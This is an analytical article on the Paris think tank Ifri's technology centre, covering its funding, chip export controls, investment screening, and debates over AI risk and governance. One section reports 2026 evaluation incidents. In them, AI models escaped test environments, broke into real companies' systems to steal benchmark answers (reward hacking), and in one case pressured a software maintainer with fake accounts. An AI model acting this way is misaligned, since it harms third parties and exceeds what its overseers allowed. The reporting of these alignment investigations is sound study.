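# Ifri's Centre for Geopolitics of Technology and its analyses of AI

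## The centre, its people and its work on chips and investment

The Centre for Geopolitics of Technology is a research centre of the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), a think tank in Paris. Its researchers study how technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI), semiconductors, 5G and satellites change relations between states, and they write mainly for officials and company managers. Ifri launched the centre in 2020, promising a "resolutely European approach". In keeping with this, many of its papers end with the question of how Europe should respond to something the US government, the Chinese government or a Californian company has done.

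Thierry de Montbrial founded Ifri itself in 1979, long before the centre, and is still its president. Ifri has been a public-utility foundation under French law since November 2022. According to its annual report, *Rapport d'activité 2025*, private contributions from companies and organisations make up more than 70 percent of its resources, and the French state adds a subsidy. The centre's web page, *Center for Geopolitics of Technology*, put the number of partner companies and organisations at over 70 in 2024, and the director's profile page, *Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde*, puts it at over 90 in 2026.

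### Donors and independence

Many of the donors have a stake in the centre's subjects. At the end of 2025 they included Google, the telecoms operator Orange, the software company Dassault Systèmes and the IT services group Capgemini, one of eight "major donors". Airbus, Thales, Safran, Naval Group and the missile maker MBDA were also donors, as were two younger military AI companies: Helsing, from Germany, and Comand AI, a French start-up that joined in 2025. Some donors are public bodies, including the French prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security and the computer science institute Inria.

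The list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how much weight any one company has. Ifri's ethics charter, which its board adopted in 2018, commits it not to defend any particular interest and requires the board to rule on any funding whose size or origin could cast doubt on the institute's independence. This safeguard is internal, and the board includes the president of L'Oréal, another major donor.

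Donors certainly get access. Executives from Helsing, Thales and Safran's AI subsidiary spoke at the centre's October 2025 seminar on bringing new companies into defence AI. This access does not necessarily give donors control over the centre's conclusions. In the same year, it published a study on how European start-ups could escape the dominance of the big technology companies, including Google. The funding is a reason to read closely when a paper recommends spending that would go to a donor, for instance on European defence technology, but it does not show that a donor paid for the recommendation.

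### From programme to centre

Alice Pannier, a political scientist who had taught at Johns Hopkins University in Washington, joined Ifri in October 2020 to start the centre, which was then a programme. Ifri gave it four themes: power (how new technologies shift strength between states), sovereignty (critical infrastructure, industrial policy and supply chains), governance (law, ethics and dealings between companies and governments) and society (work, health and climate). One of its first two studies, by Clément Tonon, presented GovTech (technology that private firms supply to public services) as a new frontier of digital sovereignty.

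Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, or of the EU, to decide on its own digital systems without depending on foreign suppliers. A ministry that keeps its files on an American company's servers has less of it than one that runs its own, because the company, or a government with power over it, can change the terms or cut off the service. By the end of 2025, Ifri had put technological sovereignty first in a new list of six themes and dropped "Society" as a heading. The other five themes were the Sino-American rivalry, emerging technology powers, governance, the overlap of civilian and military technology, and space.

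Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde has directed the centre since February 2024. From 2020 until then, she worked on military AI and arms control at Ifri's Center for Security Studies. As director, she has written a study of global AI governance. Two research fellows work with her. Mathilde Velliet, who arrived in September 2021, covers American and Chinese technology policy, and Paul Wohrer covers space.

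The centre also has three associates. Benjamin Pajot writes on digital governance, quantum technology and AI, and his AI work includes studies of its risks and a briefing on the Chinese company DeepSeek. Julien Nocetti, who also belongs to Ifri's Russia/Eurasia Center, works on Russia's digital and cyber policy. Hugo Le Picard studies European start-ups in generative AI, many of which depend on another developer's foundation model. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, such as text from much of the internet, that other firms can build applications on. Training one costs far more than building on one, so most start-ups rent access or adapt a model whose developer has made it available, and whoever controls access sets the price and the rules.

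None of these people speaks for the centre. Ifri's studies carry a notice that the opinions are the author's alone, and its charter calls for a plurality of views, so "the centre's position" can only mean what its authors have tended to argue. Ifri's centres also overlap in their work. Héloïse Fayet, who wrote about AI and nuclear risk in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2025, belongs to the Center for Security Studies, and the technology centre published a paper on the electricity demand of data centres jointly with the energy and climate centre.

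### What American export controls are for

Export controls are government limits on selling certain technologies, such as advanced chips, to certain countries. Scholars of international relations already recognise that innovation shifts power between states. In *From nonproliferation to strategic competition*, an article in the February 2025 issue of the journal *International Politics*, Velliet instead asked how a government's belief that a rival is catching up affects its export controls. She studied American policy towards China, using legal texts, speeches and interviews with the people who made the policy.

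After the Cold War, Velliet finds, Washington mostly treated export controls as a matter of law enforcement and nonproliferation. Officials reviewing a licence application asked whether the buyer might use the item in a weapon or pass it to someone who would. In the newer conception, the controls are a strategic instrument for restricting technology transfers to China, so officials also have to ask whether the sale would help China catch up. A civilian buyer who raises no weapons concerns passes the first test but may fail the second, which concerns the level of Chinese industry as a whole. She attributes the change to a new understanding of how economic and security interests connect, and to a broader idea of national security.

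Speeches and interviews are good evidence of why officials changed course, but not of whether the new policy works. In September 2024, Ifri asked Kevin Wolf, a lawyer who spent years shaping the controls inside the US government, whether they work. Ifri described the controls' stated objective as keeping the biggest possible lead over China, which summarises Velliet's newer conception. In *Strategic Stalemates*, Liu and Lee (2026) consider the controls' long-term effect doubtful. Washington has tightened its limits on advanced computing components step by step since October 2022, and Beijing has responded with curbs on critical minerals and a complaint at the World Trade Organization.

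Under Donald Trump the controls have also gained a use that fits neither of Velliet's two conceptions well. According to Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy*, they are becoming a broader instrument of trade policy and were a sticking point in a summer of talks between American and Chinese officials. It is hard to describe a limit as purely a security measure when Washington is willing to trade it away for concessions on minerals or tariffs.

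Despite this bargaining, the United States has not relaxed its controls generally. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close a gap in them. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes an interim final rule that restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. The five are Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). The aim is to stop Chinese customers from using data centres there remotely, and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) likewise describes the rules as limits on remote access. A Chinese company can send its work over the internet to a chip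 in Malaysia, for example, and get the result back without the chip entering China. If the purpose of the controls is to slow Chinese catch-up, as Velliet argues, this remote access matters about as much as a shipment of chips.

### American and European money in Chinese technology

The same worry applies to investment. Through outbound investment screening, governments limit domestic investors' funding of certain technologies in rival countries. In *How to Curb Investments in Chinese Technology*, a memo of 31 August 2023, Velliet (2023) explained the executive order that Joe Biden had signed three weeks earlier. The order provided for banning some American investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and for requiring investors to notify the government of others. The main concern, which American officials first voiced in the 1980s, was that investment also transfers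 technology and "intangible benefits". A venture capital fund, for example, brings advice, contacts and a reputation that attracts other investors. Velliet expected further measures, given the growing consensus in Congress, and noted that the EU was only beginning to think about its own.

Neither Washington nor Brussels had good figures on these investments. To supply some, Velliet (2024), in her July study *Financer son rival*, used Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding, to trace investments from 2003 to 2023 in Chinese AI, semiconductor, biotechnology and quantum technology companies. She then checked some of the results against a second database.

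American or European investors took part in only 12 percent of funding rounds, while Chinese investors made more than three-quarters of all transactions. American investors made 1,602 transactions, far more than German investors, with 49, or French investors, with 36. In *Funding A Rival*, the English version of the study, Velliet also shows how concentrated European investment was. One Paris investment firm, Cathay Capital, made about two-thirds of the French deals. Large industrial groups such as Bosch and BASF made 40 percent of the German deals, and nearly a third of German deals were in companies connected with cars, especially self-driving technology.

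She then looked for deals that might pose a security risk and found two from Europe. The Italian branch of a British fund had invested in a Chinese quantum company, and a small German fund had invested in SJ Semi, a chip company that Washington had put on a sanctions list for helping to modernise the Chinese military. The German fund invested in March 2022, after Washington listed SJ Semi in December 2020, though the study wrongly dates the listing to December 2022. On the American side, seven of the ten largest investors had backed Chinese companies that are now under US sanctions, but those companies may not have been under sanctions when the investors bought in.

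Velliet acknowledges the limits of her data. Investors often keep the sums secret, and for semiconductors more than half of the amounts since 2019 are undisclosed. Investors' nationality is even harder to establish, because she assigns it by headquarters. The most active "Chinese" investor in her ranking is Sequoia Capital China, which began as an arm of the American firm Sequoia Capital and drew about half of its investors from the United States. Elsewhere in the study she counts the same fund's stake in a quantum start-up as American. The 12 percent figure could be much higher under another definition of nationality.

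She therefore recommends that governments first push for more transparency in venture capital and build up their own capacity to analyse it. The figures also weaken one possible case for screening. If Chinese investors supply most of the money, cutting off Western investment will not leave many companies short of funds, and the case has to rest on the intangible benefits, which a count of deals cannot measure. Governments have acted without waiting for that evidence, and by 2026 Liu and Lee listed capital and personnel beside chips among the things that controls cover. ETNC's *Fragmented Europe* (2026), a report by a network of think tanks on how 22 countries deal with China as a technology power, describes Europe's approach as converging but still fragmented.

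### The flood of cheap chips that did not come

The controls mainly target the most advanced chips. Older generations, called mature-node chips, go into cars, household appliances, medical devices and tanks. A shortage of them in 2021 and 2022 cost carmakers more than $210 billion. By 2024, American and European officials feared instead that state-backed Chinese factories would make too many and sell them too cheaply.

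Ebrahimi (2024) called this fear unfounded in *Chinese Mature Node Overcapacity*, a memo that Ifri published on 7 October 2024 through this centre and its Asia centre. Arrian Ebrahimi is an outside author who was then a first-year law student at Georgetown University and had a newsletter on chip policy. Most of his argument concerns one company, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Chinese customers accounted for 47 percent of SMIC's sales in 2017 and 80 percent by 2023. Chips that SMIC sells at home do not directly flood foreign markets. Ebrahimi expects Chinese demand to keep growing, above all for connected devices. He also finds that Chinese chipmakers favour research over new factories. They spend 12 percent of revenue on research, against a global average of 7 percent for contract chipmakers.

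Ebrahimi does expect indirect harm. As Chinese buyers switch to Chinese suppliers, Western chipmakers sell more of their chips in their home markets instead, which pushes prices down there. Europe is the most exposed because nearly all of its chip industry makes mature-node chips. Tariffs on Chinese chips would do little to prevent this. Duties on finished products that contain them might do more, though he says the idea needs further study.

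The paper offers thin evidence for its confident title. SMIC's accounts do not separate older chips from advanced ones, so the 80 percent covers both. Ebrahimi also puts Chinese chipmakers' capital spending at 8 percent of revenue in one place and 12 percent a few lines later. In *China's Mature Semiconductor Overcapacity*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Andreas Schumacher compared Ebrahimi's paper (which he dates to April 2024) with several others and found no consensus. He thinks demand is the hardest part to estimate. One European chip executive has said that about half of what his company ships to China leaves again inside goods for Western buyers, so chips sold in China are not necessarily used there. Schumacher estimates that a full forecast would need to cover about 80 applications, while Ebrahimi covers three.

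Other researchers' figures on factory building are also hard to reconcile with the memo. The consultancy Rhodium Group found that Chinese firms dominated investment in new capacity for an important class of older chips, and the historian Chris Miller found that a third of the chip factories under construction worldwide were in China. In Rhodium's data, however, Chinese factories were using more of their capacity than the global average, which is evidence against a glut. *China Trends 24*, from another French think tank, Institut Montaigne, records the view that Chinese firms are close to dominating the market for these chips and will displace competitors worldwide.

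So far the market has gone roughly the way Ebrahimi said, though partly because of demand from AI, whereas his forecast rested on phones, cars and connected devices. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, reports that Chinese contract chipmakers ran at full capacity and raised prices in the first half of 2026, mostly on orders from Chinese customers. SMIC had its first $3 billion quarter with 93.7 percent of its capacity in use, and James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, says American sanctions gave it a captive AI market. AI equipment needs older chips as well as advanced ones, and Liu (2026), in *Mature-node chip scramble may persist through 2028*, describes growing pressure on the supply of older chips.

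Prices have therefore not fallen as he warned they would, but European chipmakers are losing Chinese customers. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *Securing European Chip R&D as Chinese Competition Intensifies* (2025) describes how this loss, combined with weakening demand at home, puts their research budgets at risk.

A shortage can also hide overcapacity while it lasts. Wang (2026), in *CanSemi IPO exposes strains in China's mature-node chip push*, reports that CanSemi, a chipmaker in Guangzhou, was seeking fresh capital in June 2026 despite persistent losses and negative gross margins, meaning its chips cost more to make than they sell for. If factories like CanSemi's are still running when AI demand for older chips eases, they may not find enough buyers in China.

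## Whose interests does talk of AI danger serve?

Velliet's work on export controls starts with what American officials believe about China. Benjamin Pajot, one of the centre's associates, similarly examines what companies, lobby groups and governments say about AI's promise and dangers, and what each gains by saying it. In *Les risques de l'IA* (2024), he argued that warnings of a distant catastrophe often serve the companies that build the technology. In October 2026 he applied the same suspicion to a real accident, in which AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each step.

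Both texts deal with regulatory capture, in which companies gain an advantage by shaping the rules that should restrain them.

### Two camps with one aim

Pajot describes two camps in Silicon Valley. The enthusiasts, some of whom call themselves "effective accelerationists", expect AI to bring abundance and scientific discoveries. The alarmists, or "doomers", fear that it could wipe out humanity. Pajot largely equates the alarmists with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The movement began among philosophers in Oxford who wanted to choose charities better, though Pajot treats it as a Silicon Valley product. This origin makes its fears harder to dismiss as an industry invention.

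According to Pajot, the two camps want much the same thing. Leading figures in both hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the same mental work as a human brain. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk have at times spoken for both camps, warning of disaster while racing to build what they say they fear. Pajot calls the camps' shared beliefs "tescrealism", a term he borrows from the critic Émile Torres. It is an acronym made from transhumanism, effective altruism and several related ideologies.

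Warnings can also slow competitors. Pajot lists measures that would do this: licences, declarations before a developer builds an advanced model, limits on open models, or a complete pause. One of his examples is the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI risk, demanded a moratorium. Musk, who had helped fund the institute, signed the letter while running companies that competed with the leading AI developers.

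These measures would help different firms. A licence requirement favours a company that already has lawyers and testing staff, while a pause favours one that needs time to catch up. Anyone who accuses a company of using fear strategically therefore has to say which measure it wants and where it stands relative to its competitors.

### Distant dangers and present ones

Pajot also charges that talk of extinction distracts regulators from existing problems. He writes that American companies and investors lobby in Washington and Europe to focus regulation on long-term risks, because this leaves them freer in the short term. His evidence comes mostly from press reports, many in Politico. Open Philanthropy, a foundation he describes as close to the AI companies, reportedly paid for a network of advisers in Congress. Other groups with money from technology investors lobbied on extinction risk, and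 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took up their main points in a 2023 speech.

This is good evidence of money and access, but Pajot doesn't name a case in which regulators dropped a rule on a present danger because a distant one distracted them. Some of his own footnotes suggest that regulation of present dangers continued. In February 2024, when alarm about extinction was already widespread, American state legislators were introducing about 50 AI bills a week, and the federal communications regulator outlawed automated calls that use AI-generated voices.

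He also describes a danger that companies use to argue against regulation altogether. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that too much regulation could help China overtake the United States. Pajot thought this threat had yet to be shown in generative AI. Velliet found that the belief that China is catching up lay behind export controls, which cost chip companies sales. The same belief can spare AI developers from rules at home.

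Pajot does not think that all the dangers are invented. He takes four kinds of harm seriously:

- **Disinformation.** Someone used a copy of Joe Biden's voice to discourage Democrats from voting in New Hampshire, and fakes also appeared in election campaigns in Slovakia, Argentina, Bangladesh and Indonesia.
- **Cyberattacks.** AI helps attackers write convincing messages and produce code faster, and it makes it easier for beginners to join in.
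- **Environmental cost.** Pajot cites research in which general-purpose models used about thirty times as much energy as models built for one task. Data centres also compete for water in dry places such as Arizona.
- **Inequality.** The International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could affect 60 percent of jobs in the richest countries and 20 to 40 percent in emerging ones. Pajot expects poorer countries to suffer more all the same, because they have weaker social protection and less of the infrastructure needed to benefit. They also supply many of the low-paid workers who label data and filter violent material.

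He is more guarded about biological weapons. He calls the concern legitimate but also a hobby horse of the effective altruists. Early studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, suggested to him that language models did not yet give an attacker a qualitatively new ability. He acknowledges that scientists disagree and asks for more research.

His list of present dangers has held up well. In June 2024 he could write that nobody had publicly reported a large cyberattack using generative AI. In November 2025, Anthropic said that it had thwarted the first documented large cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns and fraud. It also lists biological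 misuse, which makes that subject harder to treat as a distraction, though it doesn't prove that a model gave anyone a new ability.

Pajot's doubts about the technology itself date from 2024, when he wrote that models still had trouble with some fairly elementary problems, with context and with reliability. AI had gone through several "winters", periods when progress fell short of expectations, and he could not rule out another if investors lost patience. No such winter had come by 2026, when a single Claude model, in Anthropic's own tests, could work on one exercise for between 10 and 34 hours. It was natural to suspect that talk of models' power was marketing if the models were weak, but that suspicion now needs other support.

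### Warnings about open models

The same study applies the argument to a commercial dispute. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which the centre's reports usually call "open source". The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and sells access. Pajot observes that Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell access, stress the security risks of open models, which compete with theirs. A government that restricted open models for safety reasons would also protect closed models from competition.

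Supporters of open models have interests too. Meta, which published open models, could use AI to improve Facebook and Instagram and did not depend on selling access to it. Its support for openness also attracted like-minded researchers. Smaller developers like open models because they make starting out cheaper. Meta and IBM's AI Alliance lobbied for openness, and the Frontier Model Forum of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied for the big, mostly closed developers. The French company Mistral began with open models and then added a closed one under a partnership with Microsoft.

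Both sides have money at stake, so a lobbyist's motive doesn't show whether open models are dangerous. Pajot also considers the risk itself, and grants that a developer can do little to stop misuse after releasing an open model. But he cites early Stanford University research suggesting that the security risk is limited, provided that governments regulate it proportionately and don't put the whole burden on developers. He also points out that developers of closed models face commercial pressure to release products before they are secure.

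He feared that American politicians hostile to China might join the closed-model companies in restricting open models. A footnote complicates this, because lobbyists for open models were using the Chinese threat as well, and by May 2024 they seemed to be winning. (The use that Europe could make of open models is a separate question.)

### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. In *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*, Hendrix (2026) quotes the company's statement that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack "end to end". A few days later OpenAI announced that the attackers were its own models.

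Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, described the episode in a commentary for *Fortune*. OpenAI's researchers had given hard cybersecurity problems to two models, the company's most advanced public model and a newer, unreleased one, to measure their abilities. The models broke out of the closed test environment and entered Hugging Face's databases to steal the answers, taking thousands of actions there over several days. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks, as testers often do to find the limits of a model's abilities.

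The incident partly fits Pajot's picture of the industry. Closed-model companies had warned for years about what others might do with open models, but in this case a closed-model company's own agents attacked a firm that had lobbied for open ones. The incident also strengthens the case for caution about open models, because once a developer releases an equally capable one, it can no longer control who uses it or how.

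In *L'IA hors de sa boîte*, a briefing of 22 October 2026, Pajot blames the incident mainly on OpenAI's inadequate security settings and accuses the company of shifting its responsibility onto agentic AI. The incident and other events that summer, including a much-publicised resignation at Anthropic, had revived prophecies of an apocalypse, and the big AI companies were jointly calling for a pause and for regulation. Pajot looks for the strategies behind this sudden agreement and sees a risk of regulatory capture.

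His point about responsibility is strong. If the cause is a faulty test environment, OpenAI has to answer for it to Hugging Face. If the cause is the nature of AI agents, the accident becomes a problem for every government and company, and OpenAI can present itself as one of the experts on it. Toner also wants more scrutiny of the company, and notes that no existing policy on the most advanced models would have required it to tell even a government agency. But she disagrees about the cause. In her account, AI developers had long expected such an incident, and even the best of them still do not know how to prevent one. Agents tend towards "reward hacking", which means reaching a goal in a way the people who set it did not intend, sometimes by cheating.

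### Why the models attacked

A faulty setting can explain how a model reached an outside system. Two other sets of tests, which involved models from Anthropic, make it easier to judge whether the setting also explains the attack.

At first Anthropic explained its own cases much as Pajot explains OpenAI's. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described how Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. The models were supposed to find hidden data in a simulated network. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to operational failures and thought the models had mistaken real targets for part of the simulation.

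In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also added a fourth case. Its researchers had resumed the recorded runs from points partway through, changing the evidence that the model received. If Claude Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the targets were simulated, stronger signs that they were real should have stopped it. These signs made it more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model single pieces of the same evidence, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had acted recklessly.

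The case of another model, Claude Opus 4.7, better supports Pajot's diagnosis. The model identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions might have prevented the attack.

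The most useful comparison is with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, because it had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to learn what models can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

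The model's internet connection there did not come from a misconfiguration. One could still call the arrangement a bad setting, and AISI no longer gives agents internet access as standard in these tests. But the connection did not make the model target a stranger. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. They did not examine OpenAI's incident, so applying their findings to it is an argument by analogy, although Toner's account of models stealing answers to score well points the same way.

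These findings don't support an apocalyptic reading either. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between agents. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything, and believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. Pajot's explanation is therefore sound advice on prevention, but it doesn't fully explain the cause. This matters outside laboratories because companies give agents internet access so that they can do useful work.

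### The calls for a pause

In its September assessment, Anthropic also supports a coordinated and verifiable "pacing" of AI development to give safety research time to catch up. A reader who shares Pajot's suspicions will notice that the company proposing to regulate the speed of development is one of the leaders in the field. The agreement among the companies may have been sudden, but Anthropic's own position was older than the July incident. *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a Transformer newsletter from June 2026, reports that the company had already called for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The idea therefore did not originate with the incident, though its earlier date does not rule out a commercial motive.

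The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

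The lawsuit and Pajot's briefing both treat agreement among rivals as a warning sign, but of different harms. Pajot's briefing describes regulatory capture, in which new rules keep smaller competitors out. The lawsuit alleges an illegal agreement, in which the big companies stop competing with each other and their customers wait longer for better products. Public statements in favour of a slowdown do not by themselves prove that anyone agreed to one.

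Even a proven agreement would leave open whether the danger is real. In September 2026, Rémi Noyon, a French writer who counts himself among the sceptics, set out their usual complaint that talk of the apocalypse hides a financial bubble, the deskilling of work and the concentration of wealth (Noyon, 2026, *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?*). But he admitted that he doubted whether he and his colleagues could simply dismiss the worst case. He compared the dispute with one about climate change a decade earlier, when critics accused people who predicted collapse of dramatising. More careful accounts of who would suffer, and when, replaced those predictions, but the possibility of sudden tipping points remained hard to dismiss.

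When a company has a motive to warn of danger, there is reason to check its warning, and in this case there are ways to do so. Anthropic gains if governments adopt its idea of pacing, but it loses by admitting that its model behaved worse than it had first said. It has also given METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation. AISI sells no models, and its own experiments led to a similar conclusion about Mythos 5. The evidence about the models' behaviour therefore no longer depends on trusting the companies that want a pause.

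The case for a pause is less secure, because people who accept the same evidence can want different rules. Toner proposes that companies regularly test the best models they use internally, perhaps every quarter, and suggests that requirements to report accidents could follow. She also mentions the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic would bear most of the cost of such oversight, which would give them little protection from smaller rivals. It would be much easier for them to benefit from a rule that every developer of a large model must have a licence.

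## International rules for AI and autonomous weapons

Quarterly tests like those Toner proposes would bind only the companies that one government can reach. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, the centre's director, holds that rules for AI can therefore work only if states agree on them internationally. In *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?* (2025), published shortly before an AI summit in Paris, she asks why so many attempts at international regulation have produced so few obligations, and what kind of institution might do better. She shares Pajot's suspicion that companies play up distant dangers, but much of her explanation concerns states.

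### Three blocs and many forums

De Roucy-Rochegonde describes three blocs that regulate AI in different ways. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Companies that sell high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applications, must meet requirements on data, transparency and human oversight. Chatbot providers usually only have to tell people that they are talking to a machine. In 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, legislators added a separate category for foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose models.

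China has regulated one application at a time, first recommendation algorithms, then deepfakes, then generative AI services. Citing the researcher Matt Sheehan, de Roucy-Rochegonde writes that mid-level officials, academics and company researchers shape these rules more than Xi Jinping does. The Communist Party's main motive seems to be fear of political instability. The United States relied on voluntary promises from companies and on an executive order that Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Donald Trump revoked the order within hours of his inauguration in January 2025.

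National interests explain much of this. She argues that France had reservations about the AI Act because it wanted to help the French developer Mistral. Poorer countries are torn, since regulation could protect them from the harms of a technology they did not build but could also keep them from acquiring it.

There are also many international initiatives beyond the blocs. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a set of principles, the G7 has a voluntary code of conduct, and Britain began a series of summits in 2023. Most governments have too few diplomats to attend everything, so they focus on the forum whose rules suit them or would constrain their competitors, a practice political scientists call "forum shopping". By de Roucy-Rochegonde's count, seven countries take part in every initiative and 119 take part in none. Few countries therefore have a say in the smaller groups, but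 the count must leave out the UN's own work, because all 193 members of UNESCO, its cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

The EU hopes to bypass the forums through the "Brussels effect", in which foreign companies and governments adopt EU rules. A company that sells in Europe has to follow European rules there and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. The EU's data protection law of 2018 inspired measures in Brazil, China, South Korea and Chile. De Roucy-Rochegonde thinks the AI Act could have a similar influence, depending on how the United States and China respond.

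South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, is some evidence for this, since it also puts extra duties on high-impact uses. But a company can respond by keeping a product out of Europe, as Meta did for a time with its AI assistant, and Washington has moved away from regulation.

### How "robust" gets its meaning

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "robust", but technical committees decide what the word means in practice when they write standards. For a system that reads X-rays, for example, they would decide how blurred an image it must cope with and how many mistakes are too many. A company that follows the official European standards can presume that it complies with the Act, so the committees' decisions become the rule for most purposes.

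De Roucy-Rochegonde worries about who sits on standards committees. At one European standards institute, members pay for their seats, and a larger payment buys more votes. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), each country sends a delegation, but the delegates may work for a foreign company. In 2022, employees of the Chinese company Huawei led the Irish and Austrian delegations to ISO's committee on AI, and employees of Microsoft led the British and German ones. A Huawei job description listed "countering European legislation" among the job's objectives.

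Her source for these details is an interview with one unnamed standards expert. Leading a delegation also doesn't mean controlling it, because other experts from the country help decide its position. Still, the companies employ many of the people who understand the subject, and a small firm can rarely spare an engineer for years of meetings. Under the Act, the Commission can write its own specifications if the standards are late or inadequate.

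The EU AI Act's bans applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the rest was due to apply in August 2026, and the last part in August 2027. In November 2025, because the standards for high-risk systems were late, the European Commission proposed postponing the obligations for those systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. De Roucy-Rochegonde had seen how much the law depended on the standards committees, although the Commission proposed the delay because they were slow rather than because of corporate influence.

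### Three models for an international body

Politicians and executives have suggested several existing organisations as models for an international AI body. De Roucy-Rochegonde looks at what each could make a state or company do.

A "CERN for AI" would be modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. LAION, a nonprofit that promotes open AI research, has proposed that states run a public computing centre with about 100,000 specialised chips. Researchers from different countries could apply to use it, and all results would be public. This would make research less dependent on large companies. But the centre would have no power to inspect anyone, so a company could still train a dangerous model in its own data centre.

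The International Atomic Energy Agency promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and carries out inspections to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Sam Altman, the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, have all favoured something similar for AI. De Roucy-Rochegonde sees the appeal, because AI also has both civilian and military uses, which diplomats currently discuss separately.

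Her objection comes from the agency's history. States founded it in 1957, but it could not monitor their weapons programmes effectively until the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Following the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, she attributes the agency's success to legal agreements with its members and technical means of checking that they comply. An AI agency would start without either. It would also face a different industry, in which a few companies hold the most advanced AI and the technology spreads much more easily than enriched uranium. An open-weight model may exist in thousands of copies, with no single site for an inspector to visit.

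The third model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which collects research and sets out options without telling governments what to do. De Roucy-Rochegonde thinks an AI version would be useful, especially as companies reveal so little, but sees no path from it to a binding treaty. She slightly underrates the model. She writes that the panel organises the annual climate conferences, but these belong to a separate UN convention. The climate system therefore combines a scientific panel with a forum where states negotiate, and those negotiations have produced treaties.

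She concludes that states should agree on binding rules, with ways to verify compliance and sanctions for violations, before creating an agency to enforce them. She also wants a body to coordinate existing initiatives and divide the work between them. She hoped the Paris summit might lead to an "AI Paris Agreement". But the 2015 Paris climate agreement fits poorly with her requirements, because each country chooses its own emissions target and faces no penalty for missing it. A similar AI agreement could attract nearly every government and still lack sanctions.

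### From the Paris summit to the Security Council

The summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 produced much less than that. About 60 countries, including France, India and China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that imposed no obligations. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. A more specific text might have met Britain's objection, but it would probably have strengthened the American one. The United States was unlikely to accept inspections and sanctions when it had refused to sign a statement without obligations.

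The UN has gone further in building institutions. In September 2024 its members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, which de Roucy-Rochegonde called a possible first building block. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts will write an annual report that is relevant to policy but not prescriptive. The dialogue will bring together governments, companies and researchers, with its first session planned for Geneva in July 2026. This arrangement is close to the climate panel as she describes it, with an added forum for discussion but no treaty to negotiate.

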